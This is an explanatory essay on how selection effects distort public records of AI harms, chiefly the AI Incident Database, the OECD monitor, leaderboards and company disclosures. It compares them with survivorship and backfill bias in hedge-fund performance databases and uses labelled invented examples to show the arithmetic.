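# Selection effects in public records of AI failures, incidents and benchmark results

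## How failures and test scores get into the public record

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public catalogue of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. It listed 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%, according to *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, the annual survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). AI may have become more dangerous in 2025, but the increase alone doesn't show this. The database's editors can enter only incidents that somebody has noticed and published, and the count can rise with wider use of AI or more press coverage even if every system becomes safer.

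A selection effect is a distortion that occurs when the cases in a record differ systematically from the cases left out. Most of what the public knows about how AI systems fail, and how well they do on tests, comes from incident databases, leaderboards and AI companies' disclosures, all of which are susceptible to selection effects.

### Who keeps the records

Sean McGregor, a machine-learning safety researcher, started the AI Incident Database (AIID), which is now run by a tax-exempt organisation called the Responsible AI Collaborative. It was modelled on incident reporting in aviation, which has helped to make flying safer. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) lists product managers, risk officers and engineers as the database's intended readers. Anyone may submit a news article, court filing, research paper or social media post, and human editors decide whether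 it describes a new incident. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the database, based on 5,866 submissions. Very few people do most of this work. The AIID's contributor list credits its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 3,336 reports, well over half.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, instead uses software to compile its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news platform called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related groups into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not yet caused harm. Mengesha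 and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in AIM, several times the AIID's total. The totals differ partly because the two databases word their definitions differently.

Researchers and policymakers use both databases, and other publications repeat their totals. Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026) republishes the AIID's yearly series, with a note that it probably undercounts incidents, especially where there is less media coverage. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) urge insurers to build a shared database that adds policyholders' private data to the public cases.

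A leaderboard is a public ranking of AI models by test score or by users' votes. Stanford HAI names Artificial Analysis, Epoch's Benchmarking Hub and Arena as sites that shape how people judge models. Some operators run the tests themselves, some gather scores that developers have published, and Arena ranks models by the votes of people who compare their answers. Developers, buyers and journalists consult the results, which mostly cover reasoning, coding and mathematics, with little on safety. The models on a leaderboard also change from year to year. The company Vectara runs a leaderboard that measures how often models insert false statements when they summarise a document. Its top models had error rates of 1.3% to 2.9% in one year's AI Index and 1.8% to 5.4% in the next. Stanford HAI notes that the second set of models was different, so the higher rates do not show that models got worse.

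Developers publish company disclosures about their own products. The most detailed is usually the system card, which reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Companies with shares on American exchanges also describe AI risks in their securities filings. Companies choose what to disclose beyond what the law requires, and their readers include regulators, investors, customers and outside researchers. Stanford HAI examined which results the developers of seven leading models had reported. Nearly all of them gave scores on well-known capability tests. On nine tests of safety and responsible behaviour, most results were missing, and only Claude Opus 4.5 had results for more than two. The developers do test for safety and responsible behaviour privately, and they do red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave. But they rarely publish the results in a form that can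 be compared with a competitor's.

### What a count is made of

Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count of incidents mixes at least three things: how readily people observe and report incidents, how widely AI systems are in use, and how often a given amount of use leads to harm. The relation between them is a simple product:

recorded cases = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × inclusion probability

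Exposure is the amount of use, or the number of people affected, that creates an opportunity for harm. Inclusion probability is the chance that a real event appears in a given record. Exposure times the number of harms per unit of exposure gives the number of real harms, and the inclusion probability is the share of them that appears in the record.

An invented example shows how far the record and the risk can part company.

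| | Year one | Year two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 10 million | 30 million | × 3 |
| Harms per use | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 | × ½ |
| Real harms | 100 | 150 | × 1.5 |
| Inclusion probability | 5% | 10% | × 2 |
| Recorded cases | 5 | 15 | × 3 |

The record triples in size while harm per use halves. Total harm still rises by half because use grows faster than safety improves, so someone who cares about the total number of victims is right to be worried, though the increase is smaller than the record suggests. Someone who relies on the record to judge whether the product is riskier to use than it was last year will wrongly conclude that it is.

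The error can also go the other way, with the number of records staying the same while harm increases. If use stays at 10 million and harm per use doubles to one in 50,000, there are 200 harms instead of 100. But if the inclusion probability also falls to 2.5%, perhaps because newspapers have lost interest, there are still five records.

For the AI Index figures, the changes in exposure, harm per use and inclusion probability must multiply to 362 divided by 233, or about 1.55. If the inclusion probability stayed the same, harm per use fell by almost half if exposure tripled, but rose by about 30% if exposure grew by only a fifth. The database doesn't provide any of the three values. Exposure certainly grew in some areas. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the number of Americans using chatbots weekly rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to about 243 million in December 2025. But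 the AIID also covers self-driving cars, facial recognition and trading algorithms, and no single measure of use fits all of these.

The equation also treats each recorded case as one harm, but a single record often covers many. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and the AIID has one entry for the whole affair. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes the difficulty this creates for editors. A chatbot with millions of users can fail thousands of them in nearly the same way, and a database that tried to list each occasion would need some way to group them. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents (systems that take actions on a user's behalf), gives a malware campaign one record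 however many victims it had. It concludes that its counts "track who publishes" and that none of them estimates how often failures occur.

### Six filters

Mengesha and colleagues describe the path into an incident database as a funnel with six filters. An event must pass all six to be recorded, so its probability of inclusion is the product of its chances of passing each filter, given that it passed the earlier ones.

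The first step is detection, which requires someone to be able to see the harm. Everyone at the scene of a fatal crash can see it, but an applicant whom a credit-scoring model has marked down because of their postcode sees only a refusal. The second step is attribution, which means recognising that an AI system was at fault. The applicant may well blame the bank or bad luck. Paeth and colleagues note that this judgement is counterfactual, since it depends on whether the harm would have happened without the system, and that sometimes nobody will ever be able to tell.

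The third filter is whether someone records the harm and the record survives. A company's logs may omit the inputs and outputs that matter, and people can corrupt or destroy the logs, so even a legal duty to report would leave gaps.

The fourth, disclosure, requires that the record reach someone who reports it. Companies seldom report their own failures. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched 1,901 incidents with the US securities filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them in their filings. Companies can also disclose failures elsewhere, so the overall rate may be higher. Still, the low rate in filings helps explain why incident databases rely mainly on journalism. Governments also withhold information. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of terrorism-related incidents, which authorities suppress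 for national security.

Capture, the step at which a database picks up a report, has always depended at the AIID on who was looking and where. According to the AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology*, a research assistant, Sam Yoon, put together most of the first collection by searching Google and reading the likely links on the first three pages of results. Most contributors today submit articles they come across in their ordinary reading, though some set up keyword alerts or use machine translation to cover the foreign press. Stanford HAI finds the resulting coverage skewed toward English-language media and high-visibility incidents. AIM searches more widely, but it gathers articles for only four days after an event, and an article that appears later is likely to be entered as a separate event. Capture can therefore overcount incidents as well as miss them, because one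 much-discussed accident may take up several entries.

The last test is scope, or whether the report fits the database's definition. It can exclude most candidates. AIM's software examines about 1,000 AI-related events a day and keeps somewhere between ten and thirty as incidents or hazards (the OECD's page gives both figures). Most of the rest is ordinary AI news in which nobody was harmed.

The combined loss can be large even if no single filter removes a large share of events. If 80% of events get through each filter, 26% get through all six. At 70%, 12% get through, and at 60%, 4.7% do, close to the 5% of the first year in the example above. Small improvements also compound, so raising the rate at each filter from 60% to 68% more than doubles the inclusion probability, to 9.9%. A few more reporters on the subject, slightly better logs and a somewhat more alert public would be enough to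 double the count with no change in the number of harms.

The rates also vary enormously by type of harm. Mengesha and colleagues expect high inclusion for harms that are sudden, dramatic, clearly caused by AI and suffered by English speakers with the means to complain, and low inclusion for slow, diffuse harms to people the press rarely covers. The table uses their two cases with invented percentages. Each percentage is the share of events that pass a filter after passing the earlier ones.

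| Filter | Fatal crash of a self-driving car, investigated by a regulator | Credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 99% | 20% |
| Attribution | 90% | 30% |
| Recording | 95% | 50% |
| Disclosure | 90% | 20% |
| Capture | 80% | 30% |
| Scope | 95% | 80% |
| All six | 58% | 0.14% |

If each kind of harm occurred 1,000 times, the database would hold about 579 crashes and one case of unfair credit scoring. Someone who counted the entries by type would conclude that crashes make up nearly all the harm AI does.

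Changes in the mix of harms over time also affect the size of the record. Suppose that the next year brings 500 crashes and 3,000 unfair credit scores, and every filter stays the same. Harms rise by 75%, from 2,000 to 3,500, but the number of entries falls by about half, from 580 to 294, because more of the harm is now where few people are looking.

The share may be even lower than 0.14% for some kinds of failure. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that in 2025 American users had about 4 million conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found twelve matching entries in the AIID for that year. The comparison is rough because the estimate extends OpenAI's figures to every other company's chatbot, and a few of the twelve entries cover many conversations. But the estimate would have to be too high by several orders of magnitude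 for the database to look like a fair sample.

### Four ways to distort a record

Funnels of this kind produce some recurrent distortions, and finance researchers met the same ones decades ago in databases of investment funds.

An inclusion threshold is the rule that decides whether a case enters a record. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, instruct editors that a chatbot's wrong answer is usually not an incident if nobody relied on it, but is one if someone acted on it and was harmed. This rule is sensible for a catalogue of harms, but it means that the entries cannot show how often chatbots give wrong answers, because harmless errors are usually left out. Editors who loosened or tightened the rule would also change the number of entries, even if AI systems failed and caused harm as often as before.

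In voluntary reporting, the party holding the information decides whether to disclose it. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that around 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues note that, as of May 2026, there was no comparable figure for Google's Gemini, the second most used chatbot. Anyone who tallies known cases by company will in effect mistake the missing figure for a zero, and the firm that published will look worse than the firm that did not. People who send reports to the AIID also choose what to send. MIT researchers who classify its entries by type and severity say some sampling bias is inevitable and treat the trends in their charts as indicative only.

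Delisting is the removal or withdrawal of a fund, model or entry from a record, or the end of its reporting. It can make a count more accurate. For example, when AIID editors find that two entries describe the same event, they retire the duplicate and redirect its number to the remaining entry. But delisting distorts the record when the removed entries differ systematically from the rest. On a hypothetical leaderboard of ten models, seven score 70 and three score 40, for an average of 61. If the developers of the three weaker models withdraw them, the average rises to 70 although no model has improved. Judging the whole group by the members still in the record is called survivorship bias.

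Backfilling means adding entries to a record under earlier dates. In September 2026 the AI Incident Database's front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, listed Incident 1690, in which a police lieutenant in Kechi, Kansas, used a licence-plate reader system to follow his estranged wife's movements. The news story behind the entry dates from October 2022. A count of 2022 incidents would have missed this one if it used a snapshot (a dated copy of the database) from the nearly four years in between. The totals of 233 and 362 could change in the same way, and Stanford HAI warns in a footnote that they may no longer match those on the AIID's own site.

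## Four readings of what the records show

People who work closely with these records agree that they are incomplete but disagree about what a reader can conclude from them. There are four main positions. Some hold that the records miss most failures and so understate the risk. Others hold that the counts overstate the growth in danger, because they have risen largely as people use AI more and journalists write about it more. Some researchers think they can measure and correct the bias. Their critics reply that no correction can turn press reports and voluntary disclosures into failure rates. Several people hold more than one of these views, including some who run the AI Incident Database.

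### Most failures go unrecorded

The AIID misses incidents because journalists cover only some of them and contributors submit only some of that coverage, according to *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026). It quotes Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, who calls all the world's reporting "a fraction of the lived realities of everybody experiencing AI harms". The OECD likewise supposes, in its overview *AI Incidents*, that the media and academic publications report only a small subset of incidents.

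People who hold this view also explain which failures the records miss. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children, uses three news-based databases and finds that they favour sudden, alarming events. When a child becomes dependent on a chatbot over a year, there is usually no single event for a newspaper to report. All 1,331 accounts also come from journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms rather than from children themselves.

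Definitions and concealment keep more cases out of the records. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) relies on two databases that define an incident as a single event, and one of them also requires the event to be sudden. These definitions cover an image generator copying a protected picture but exclude a fall in the value of artists' work over many years. According to the paper, people who use generative AI at work or university without permission also often hide it, so a common practice may leave few reports.

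Atherton's own searches also support this view. Atherton had set out to find incidents that received little or no attention abroad, and reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election led Atherton to read the local press and work backwards in time. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 148 entries that the AIID added from May to July 2026, and at least fifteen concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Kosovo may be an unusually rich case because elections attract fakes, but there are presumably many more such incidents in other countries whose newspapers nobody has searched.

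Mengesha and colleagues conclude that an incident count is usually a minimum. Even a database that enters some incidents twice probably holds fewer than occurred, because so many are missing. If so, a low count is no reassurance, and a regulator who waits for the databases to contain more incidents will act late.

### Counts grow with use and attention

Atherton also accepts that the rise in recorded incidents partly reflects greater media scrutiny, as Booth reports. The OECD's monitoring team has developed this argument furthest. At a conference in January 2026, the OECD (2026) reported that the number of incidents in its monitor was rising but that their share of all AI-related events in the news was stable. By December, according to the front page of the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the share had fallen. The total had meanwhile reached about 19,565 incidents and hazards,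 roughly a third more than Mengesha and colleagues counted earlier in the year. (The OECD asks readers not to take the monitor's contents as its official view.)

The reasoning is that if all AI news grows together, growth in the bad news isn't evidence that AI is getting worse. A newspaper that puts five more reporters on the subject will print more about product launches, lawsuits and accidents. Attention can even create entries by itself. In early December 2026 the monitor's software classed a set of interviews as a hazard, although no AI system had done anything. In the interviews, Elon Musk warned that AI could lead to human extinction.

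A share of the news is a weak substitute for a rate of harm, though. A month of big product launches can lower the share even if the number of accidents stays the same. Shares also depend on what interests editors. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts reports into 14 themes and finds that some gain coverage relative to the rest, some come and go, and some decline. A theme may decline because the harm has become rarer or because journalists have lost interest.

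Trout and colleagues explain that when public interest in AI rises, use and reports of incidents tend to rise together, so an insurer may overestimate how many incidents the extra use has caused. Companies' own figures have a similar problem, because firms that spend more on detecting abuse find more of it. A firm that doubles its monitoring staff may report more abuse in a year when the actual amount stayed the same.

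All of this is compatible with total harm growing. Mengesha and colleagues, for instance, estimate that chatbots' harmful responses about self-harm rose in number from 2024 to 2025 but fell as a share of conversations on the subject.

This reading is also compatible with the view that most failures go unrecorded, because it concerns the trend in harm rather than the level. The table applies three invented pairs of inclusion probabilities to the AIID's counts of 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025.

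| Inclusion probability, 2024 | Inclusion probability, 2025 | Real incidents, 2024 | Real incidents, 2025 | Real change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 23,300 | 36,200 | +55% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 23,300 | 24,100 | +4% |
| 1.5% | 1% | 15,500 | 36,200 | +133% |

In every row, the database misses at least 98.5% of incidents, so it badly understates how many occur. When coverage improves from 1% to 1.5%, the database also greatly overstates the growth in incidents.

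They conflict only if coverage is getting worse, as in the last row, where the record also understates the growth. Trout and colleagues suspect this is happening. A single failure becomes less newsworthy as AI becomes routine, and they think the resulting underreporting heavily outweighs the effect of extra attention.

Leaderboards have the opposite bias from incident databases. An incident database collects failures, and the most dramatic ones are the most likely to be included. Developers have an incentive to put good results on a leaderboard and leave poor ones off, so the omitted results are mostly poor. A reader who takes the entries in each as typical will overestimate how dramatic AI failures usually are and how good AI models usually are.

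### Known biases can be corrected

Epidemiologists usually have to estimate a disease's spread from incomplete case counts, and Mengesha and colleagues think AI incidents call for the same approach. Like pathogens, AI systems reach populations of unknown size, exposure is hard to measure directly, and reporting is incomplete and uneven. Finance researchers faced a comparable task when they corrected fund databases that no longer included failed funds. The people behind the proposal include Sean McGregor, who started the AIID, and Simon Mylius, who works on MIT's classification of its entries.

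Their main argument concerns change over time. Suppose a database catches 2% of a certain kind of incident every year. Its count is far too low, but if it goes from 20 to 30, real incidents have gone from 1,000 to 1,500, and the 50% increase is correct. In general,

recorded₂ ÷ recorded₁ = (real₂ × p₂) ÷ (real₁ × p₁)

where p is the inclusion probability and the numbers mark the two periods. If p is the same in both, it cancels, and the analyst never needs to know it. This works best for one narrowly defined harm at a time, since a change in the mix of harms alters the average p even if the p of each kind stays put. Mengesha and colleagues therefore begin by fixing who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts and over what period. If the plausible range for an estimate spans more than a factor of 100, they decline to answer.

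An analyst who doubts that coverage is stable can try to model how it changes. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) combines the AIID's entries with measures of exposure, such as the miles driven by self-driving cars in California, and with a model of the delay between an event and its report. It also uses Google search interest to separate real changes in risk from spikes in attention. But a serious accident also makes people search, so a model that attributes too much of a spike to attention will underestimate the real danger.

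An analyst can also ask how large the bias would have to be to overturn a finding. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends bounds of a kind that the economist Charles Manski developed. In their simplest form, they require no assumptions about the unreported cases. Suppose that 30% of reported failures did serious harm and that half of all failures go unreported. If none of the unreported failures was serious, the true share is 15%, and if all of them were, it is 65%. With 90% unreported, the range is 3% to 93%. These bounds don't understate the uncertainty, but if as much is missing as Atherton believes, the analyst learns almost nothing from them.

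The same paper suggests a second check, the E-value, for comparisons between groups. Suppose harm appears to be RR times as common with highly automated systems as with others. For a hidden factor to explain the whole difference, it would have to raise the probability of both high automation and harm by a ratio of at least

RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

which is about 3.4 when RR is 2. This is useful against the objection that some third thing causes both. It is less useful against selective reporting, which can create a difference without any common cause, for example if journalists simply prefer stories about robots.

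### News reports are not a sample

The Kosovo entries can also be used to argue against trying to correct for selection effects. Atherton warns readers not to use such clusters to measure how often harms occurred in a country, at a company or during a period, because they partly reflect what the editors chose to research. A correction requires the probability that an incident is recorded to be either stable or known. For Kosovo, that probability rose by an unknown amount within three months because one editor got curious.

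Limits on collection can also lower the number of recorded incidents. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024), a student project on the AIID's blog, attributes the database's low intake of reports in 2022 to such limits rather than to a real fall in incidents. It concludes that nobody can extrapolate the total number of incidents from the AIID. Booth reports that recorded cases of malicious use have risen eightfold since 2022. Unless editors have since added the missing reports, some of that growth reflects the low intake in 2022.

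The counting problem that Paeth and colleagues describe also supports a deeper objection, though they use it to argue for better editing, not for abandoning analysis. Some harms have no natural unit, so better coverage would not settle how to count them. A disinformation campaign may run for years in several countries and consist of thousands of posts, and an editor could count it as one incident or as thousands. The AIID has entries for whole campaigns and also an entry for a single deepfake of Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady, because journalists covered that one separately.

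Some people who accept these arguments want official data. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared nine safety-critical American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals, and found that eight have reporting systems beyond independent databases. They consider the AI databases a good first step but say that companies and governments have not backed them. Most of the AIID's top contributors, for example, come from civil society. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, criticise the United States for having no concerted policy for collecting incident data. Their publisher, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls for a comprehensive policy on how such data are collected, classified and shared.

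McGregor seems to fall between the camps. An essay by McGregor on the AI Incident Database's site calls the database "the world's standard measure of AI harms in the real world", which is hard to reconcile with Atherton's warnings about counting its entries. But McGregor thinks that efforts to obtain safety data have probably reached an impasse, and recommends that companies better integrate their legal and engineering departments.

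In *From Incidents to Insights*, Isabel Richards, Claire Benn and Miri Zilka accept that the AIID is not a straightforward map of underlying incidents, and instead use it to study who answers for a harm once it has become public. They took all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the database in March 2025, and classified the incidents by who was harmed and by whether the system's developer and its deployer, which put it to use, were known.

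The AIID's editors had tagged 163 of the reports, covering 48 incidents, as responses from developers or deployers. Richards and colleagues found that only five were official responses. One was a Microsoft blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release. The other tagged reports mostly contained company remarks prompted by journalists or regulators, or the reactions of victims, parents and legislators.

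Richards and colleagues found that incidents were more likely to have a tagged response when the developer and deployer were both unknown than when a single organisation was both, although one would expect the opposite. A single organisation filled both roles in about 45% of all incidents but in only 33% of those with a response. Incidents in which both were unknown made up 9.4% of the database and 29% of those with a response. Most of these involved deepfakes. At a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, for example, fake nude images of female students circulated and nobody could trace the perpetrators. Parents organised meetings, the police investigated, and two members of Congress reintroduced a bill against such images. Richards and colleagues suggest that people turned to schools and lawmakers because they had nobody else to hold responsible.

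The percentages rest on only 48 incidents, and selection may affect them too. A deepfake case at a school may reach the newspapers because parents protested, while a fatal car crash gets coverage whether or not anyone protests. If so, the recorded deepfake cases drew more reaction than the unrecorded ones, and the contrast with other incidents is partly due to how cases enter the record. Richards and colleagues say the patterns they found are not necessarily representative. Their approach works better for the sequence of events in Westfield, because a reader can learn from that sequence without knowing how typical it was.

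### Where the views part

The share of incidents missing from a database affects the trend in its counts as well as their level. Better coverage can raise the count by at most 11% in a database that already records 90% of incidents, but one that records 1% can double its count by recording 2%. So if Atherton is right about how much is missing, very little extra attention could produce a large increase, and the counts are harder to correct. Comparisons between companies are also doubtful because, as Allmendinger and colleagues note, databases that rely on media coverage overrepresent large, English-speaking companies.

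Mengesha and colleagues need the omissions to be stable over time, or need a way to measure how they change. Editors' searches, journalists' interests and companies' monitoring budgets all change, and not necessarily in the same direction. The omissions may also be stable for one kind of harm but not for another, so a single judgement about stability is unlikely to hold for a whole database.

An analyst can estimate what a record misses by comparing it with an independent list of the same events. Regulators' crash filings may provide such a list for vehicles. For other systems, *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* recommends working with the companies that deploy them and using their private audit data, including logs of failures that someone caught in time. The AIID and the OECD's monitor are poor checks on each other because they probably draw on many of the same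 news sources, so an incident that no newspaper covered is likely to be missing from both.

Mandatory reporting would not entirely remove selection. A law can require a company to report what it knows, but the company may not know about a harm, and criminals will not report their own scams. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the American aviation regulator's reporting systems. That is far higher than anyone supposes the rate is for AI, but a bird strike is a discrete event, often witnessed by a pilot, which makes it easier to notice than a biased credit score. Wei and Heim also warn that people who fear fines may keep quiet, which would give official records a selection effect of their own.

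## How researchers corrected fund-performance databases

Hedge funds are private investment funds for institutions and wealthy people. Unlike American mutual funds, which anyone can buy, they do not have to publish their returns. Most research on hedge funds therefore relies on commercial databases such as TASS, HFR and BarclayHedge, which contain only what managers choose to send. Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to find out how misleading these databases are, and in several cases they could check the data against figures that regulators or investors held.

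### Why funds report

Listing in a database is a form of marketing for hedge funds. For most of the period that researchers have studied, American rules barred these funds from advertising to the public. A listing let a fund show its results to pension funds, endowments, banks and consultants without breaking those rules, though the vendor had to ensure that only qualified investors saw them.

In *Inferring Reporting-Related Biases in Hedge Fund Databases from Hedge Fund Equity Holdings*, Agarwal, Fos and Jiang (2013) weigh the benefits of listing in a database against the drawbacks. Monthly returns and a description of the strategy can help rivals work out how a fund trades. A manager who lists also has to keep reporting in bad months and can no longer show investors only a flattering period. Database subscribers tend to be smaller investors who leave sooner after losses. A successful fund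 that already has all the money it can use gains little by listing, so the funds in a database are not simply the best ones.

Agarwal and colleagues found that fund companies were more likely to start reporting when they were young and had just done well, and less likely when large amounts of money were already entering the industry. It is less clear whether listing brings in money. Inflows did not rise significantly in the year after a company began to report, although some companies may list because they expect existing investors to leave. Barth, Joenväärä and colleagues (2020), in *The Hedge Fund Industry is Bigger (and has Performed Better) Than You Think*, found that investors put considerably more new money into funds in public databases than into other funds, even though the funds in public databases had earned less.

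### Dead funds

Early databases dropped a fund's whole history when it stopped reporting. Funds often stop after heavy losses, so the average of the remaining funds was too high. The size of the error is a matter of arithmetic:

overstatement = share of dead funds × (average return of live funds − average return of dead funds)

Jorion and Schwarz (2017), in *The Fix is In*, quote a 2005 estimate by Burton Malkiel and Atanu Saha that live funds earned 8.4 percentage points a year more than dead ones. If dead funds make up a quarter of the full record, leaving them out raises the average annual return by 2.1 percentage points.

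Estimates of the bias vary widely. *Hedge Funds: The Living and the Dead* (Liang, 2000) lists several from the late 1990s, the lowest of which is 0.16 percentage points a year. William Fung and David Hsieh put the bias at 1.5 points in 1998, and another team found 3 points for offshore funds. *Welcome to the Dark Side*, which covers 1994 to 2001, reports about 2 points for hedge funds overall but 4 to 6 for small, young and leveraged funds (leveraged funds invest borrowed money). Liang suspected that the databases themselves caused some of the disagreement. Fung and Hsieh also pointed out in 2000 that some hedge funds leave databases because they have failed, while others leave because they are full and have stopped looking for investors. A database that loses many successful funds along with the failures has a smaller bias.

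Survivorship can also make luck look like skill, as Stephen Brown, William Goetzmann, Roger Ibbotson and Stephen Ross showed in 1992. Suppose that 100 cautious managers earn nothing every year, while 100 gamblers gain or lose 10% each year with even odds. Fifty gamblers win in the first year, and 25 of them win again in the second, so winning once predicts nothing. But if the database deletes everyone who has a losing year, only the cautious managers and the 25 gamblers who won twice remain, so every first-year winner still in the record also won in the second year.

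Missing funds can also hide a real pattern. Joenväärä, Kosowski and Tolonen compared five databases in *New 'Stylized Facts' about Hedge Funds and Database Selection Bias* (2011). In three of them, funds that had recently done well went on to beat funds that had recently done badly. There was no such persistence in the other two, EurekaHedge and Morningstar, which had very little information about funds that died before 2004. Joenväärä and colleagues think the worst performers, which would have gone on doing badly, were missing from the comparison. Average returns were also higher in these two databases.

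Most vendors have corrected for survivorship bias since 1994 by keeping dead funds in their databases, and Jorion and Schwarz consider the problem largely solved for later years. Researchers also merge databases, because about 70% of funds report to only one of the main ones, and a fund that has disappeared from TASS may still be operating and reporting to HFR. In *Hedge Fund Performance*, Joenväärä, Kauppila and colleagues (2019) combined seven databases and found a significantly lower average return than in some of the individual databases.

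### Backfilled years

When a manager lists a fund, the vendor usually accepts its earlier returns as well. A manager can run a new fund privately for a few years, then list it if the results are good and close it if they are bad. The database receives the complete history of the success and nothing about the failure. Here the problem is extra good years, so the formula changes:

overstatement = share of backfilled returns × (average backfilled return − average return after listing)

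Malkiel and Saha estimated that backfilled returns were 7.3 percentage points a year higher than returns that were not backfilled. If 40% of the returns in a database are backfilled, the overall average is about 2.9 points too high.

For a long time, the usual correction was to drop the first 12 or 24 months of each fund's returns. Fung and Hsieh dropped 12 months in 2000 and estimated the bias at 1.4 percentage points a year. Jorion and Schwarz tested this rule on the 2016 versions of TASS and HFR, where they could compare the date of each fund's first return with the date the vendor added the fund.

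Cutting the first one or two years of each fund's returns is about right for the median fund, which had 16 months of backfilled returns, but about 10% of funds had more than six years and 5% had more than ten. A fund with ten backfilled years adds as many backfilled months to the database as ten funds with one year each, and the cut removes only one or two of those years. It also removes returns that were not backfilled, from funds that listed promptly. Before any cut, 40% of the returns were backfilled. After a 24-month cut, 29% of the remaining returns still were. Jorion and Schwarz conclude that the usual cut reduces the backfilled share by only about a quarter.

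The table gives their average annual returns.

| Returns included | TASS, 1994–2015 | HFR, 1996–2015 | Combined, 1994–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.2% | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| Without each fund's first 12 months | 9.1% | 9.3% | 9.2% |
| Without the first 24 months | 8.8% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Without the first 36 months | 8.8% | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| Only after the listing date | 5.7% | 6.8% | 5.9% |

In the combined data, the 24-month rule lowers the average by 1.4 points, and using the listing dates lowers it by 4.4. The larger drop comes partly from 1994, when 99% of the returns were backfilled and the rest averaged −16%. Without that year, the drop is about 3.6 points, still two and a half times the drop from the 24-month rule.

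Several accepted findings also depended on backfilling. Small funds in TASS seemed to beat large ones by 0.77 percentage points a quarter, and young funds seemed to beat old ones by 1.08. Both differences largely disappeared when Jorion and Schwarz used listing dates to remove backfilled returns, because funds are small and young in the years before they list. High-fee funds had also seemed to perform better, apparently because managers set high fees when they had an impressive backfilled record to show. Performance still persisted after the correction, with the best recent performers in TASS beating the worst by 1.83 points over the next quarter, compared with 1.93 before.

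The backfilled share of returns for recent years is always lower than it will be later. In a 2006 copy of TASS, only 6% of the returns for 2005 were backfilled, because most of the managers who would add returns for that year had not yet listed. In the 2016 data, the figure was 41%.

The listing date is often missing, however. Many vendors never recorded it, and TASS stopped filling in the field after March 2011. Standard code treats a blank date as meaning that nothing was backfilled, so researchers could make the error without noticing. Jorion and Schwarz had monthly snapshots of TASS and could look up the month in which each fund first appeared. The TASS average is 5.7% with those dates and 7.0% with the dates TASS supplied.

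For databases without snapshots, Jorion and Schwarz use funds' identification numbers to estimate when they were listed. Vendors generally number funds in the order they add them, so funds with neighbouring numbers probably joined at about the same time. Each fund must also have been operating when it joined. In one example, five funds in HFR are numbered between 24860 and 24865. The last to start had its first return in July 2008, and the first to stop had its last in January 2011, so a shared listing date must lie between those months. In a group of five, the shortest backfilled history is typically about five months, which gives an estimated listing date of December 2008. The true date was the end of November.

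The full method takes funds in groups of 20, finds the month in which the most funds in the group have returns, and adds a short allowance for backfilling. It came within three months of the true listing date for 52% of funds and within a year for 82%. A fixed cut-off of 12 or 24 months came within three months for only about 10%. In HFR, the method kept 91% of the genuine returns, and 6% of all the returns it kept were backfilled. Jorion and Schwarz applied it to BarclayHedge, which has no listing dates, and found a bias of 3.3 percentage points a year.

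### An example with five funds

The next table shows the annual returns, in per cent, of five invented funds. An asterisk marks a backfilled return. Fund E closed at the end of the fourth year, and the vendor deleted it from the database.

| Fund | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Listed at the start of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 5 | 8 | 4 | Year 1 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 | Year 1 |
| C | 18* | 14* | 6 | 4 | Year 3 |
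| D | 20* | 15* | 13* | 6 | Year 4 |
| E (closed) | 6 | 3 | −1 | −12 | Year 1 |

An investor who opens the database in the fifth year sees only funds A to D, with all their returns.

| Returns included | Number of annual returns | Their sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live funds, all years | 16 | 144 | 9% |
| With fund E added back | 20 | 140 | 7% |
| With backfilled years removed as well | 15 | 60 | 4% |

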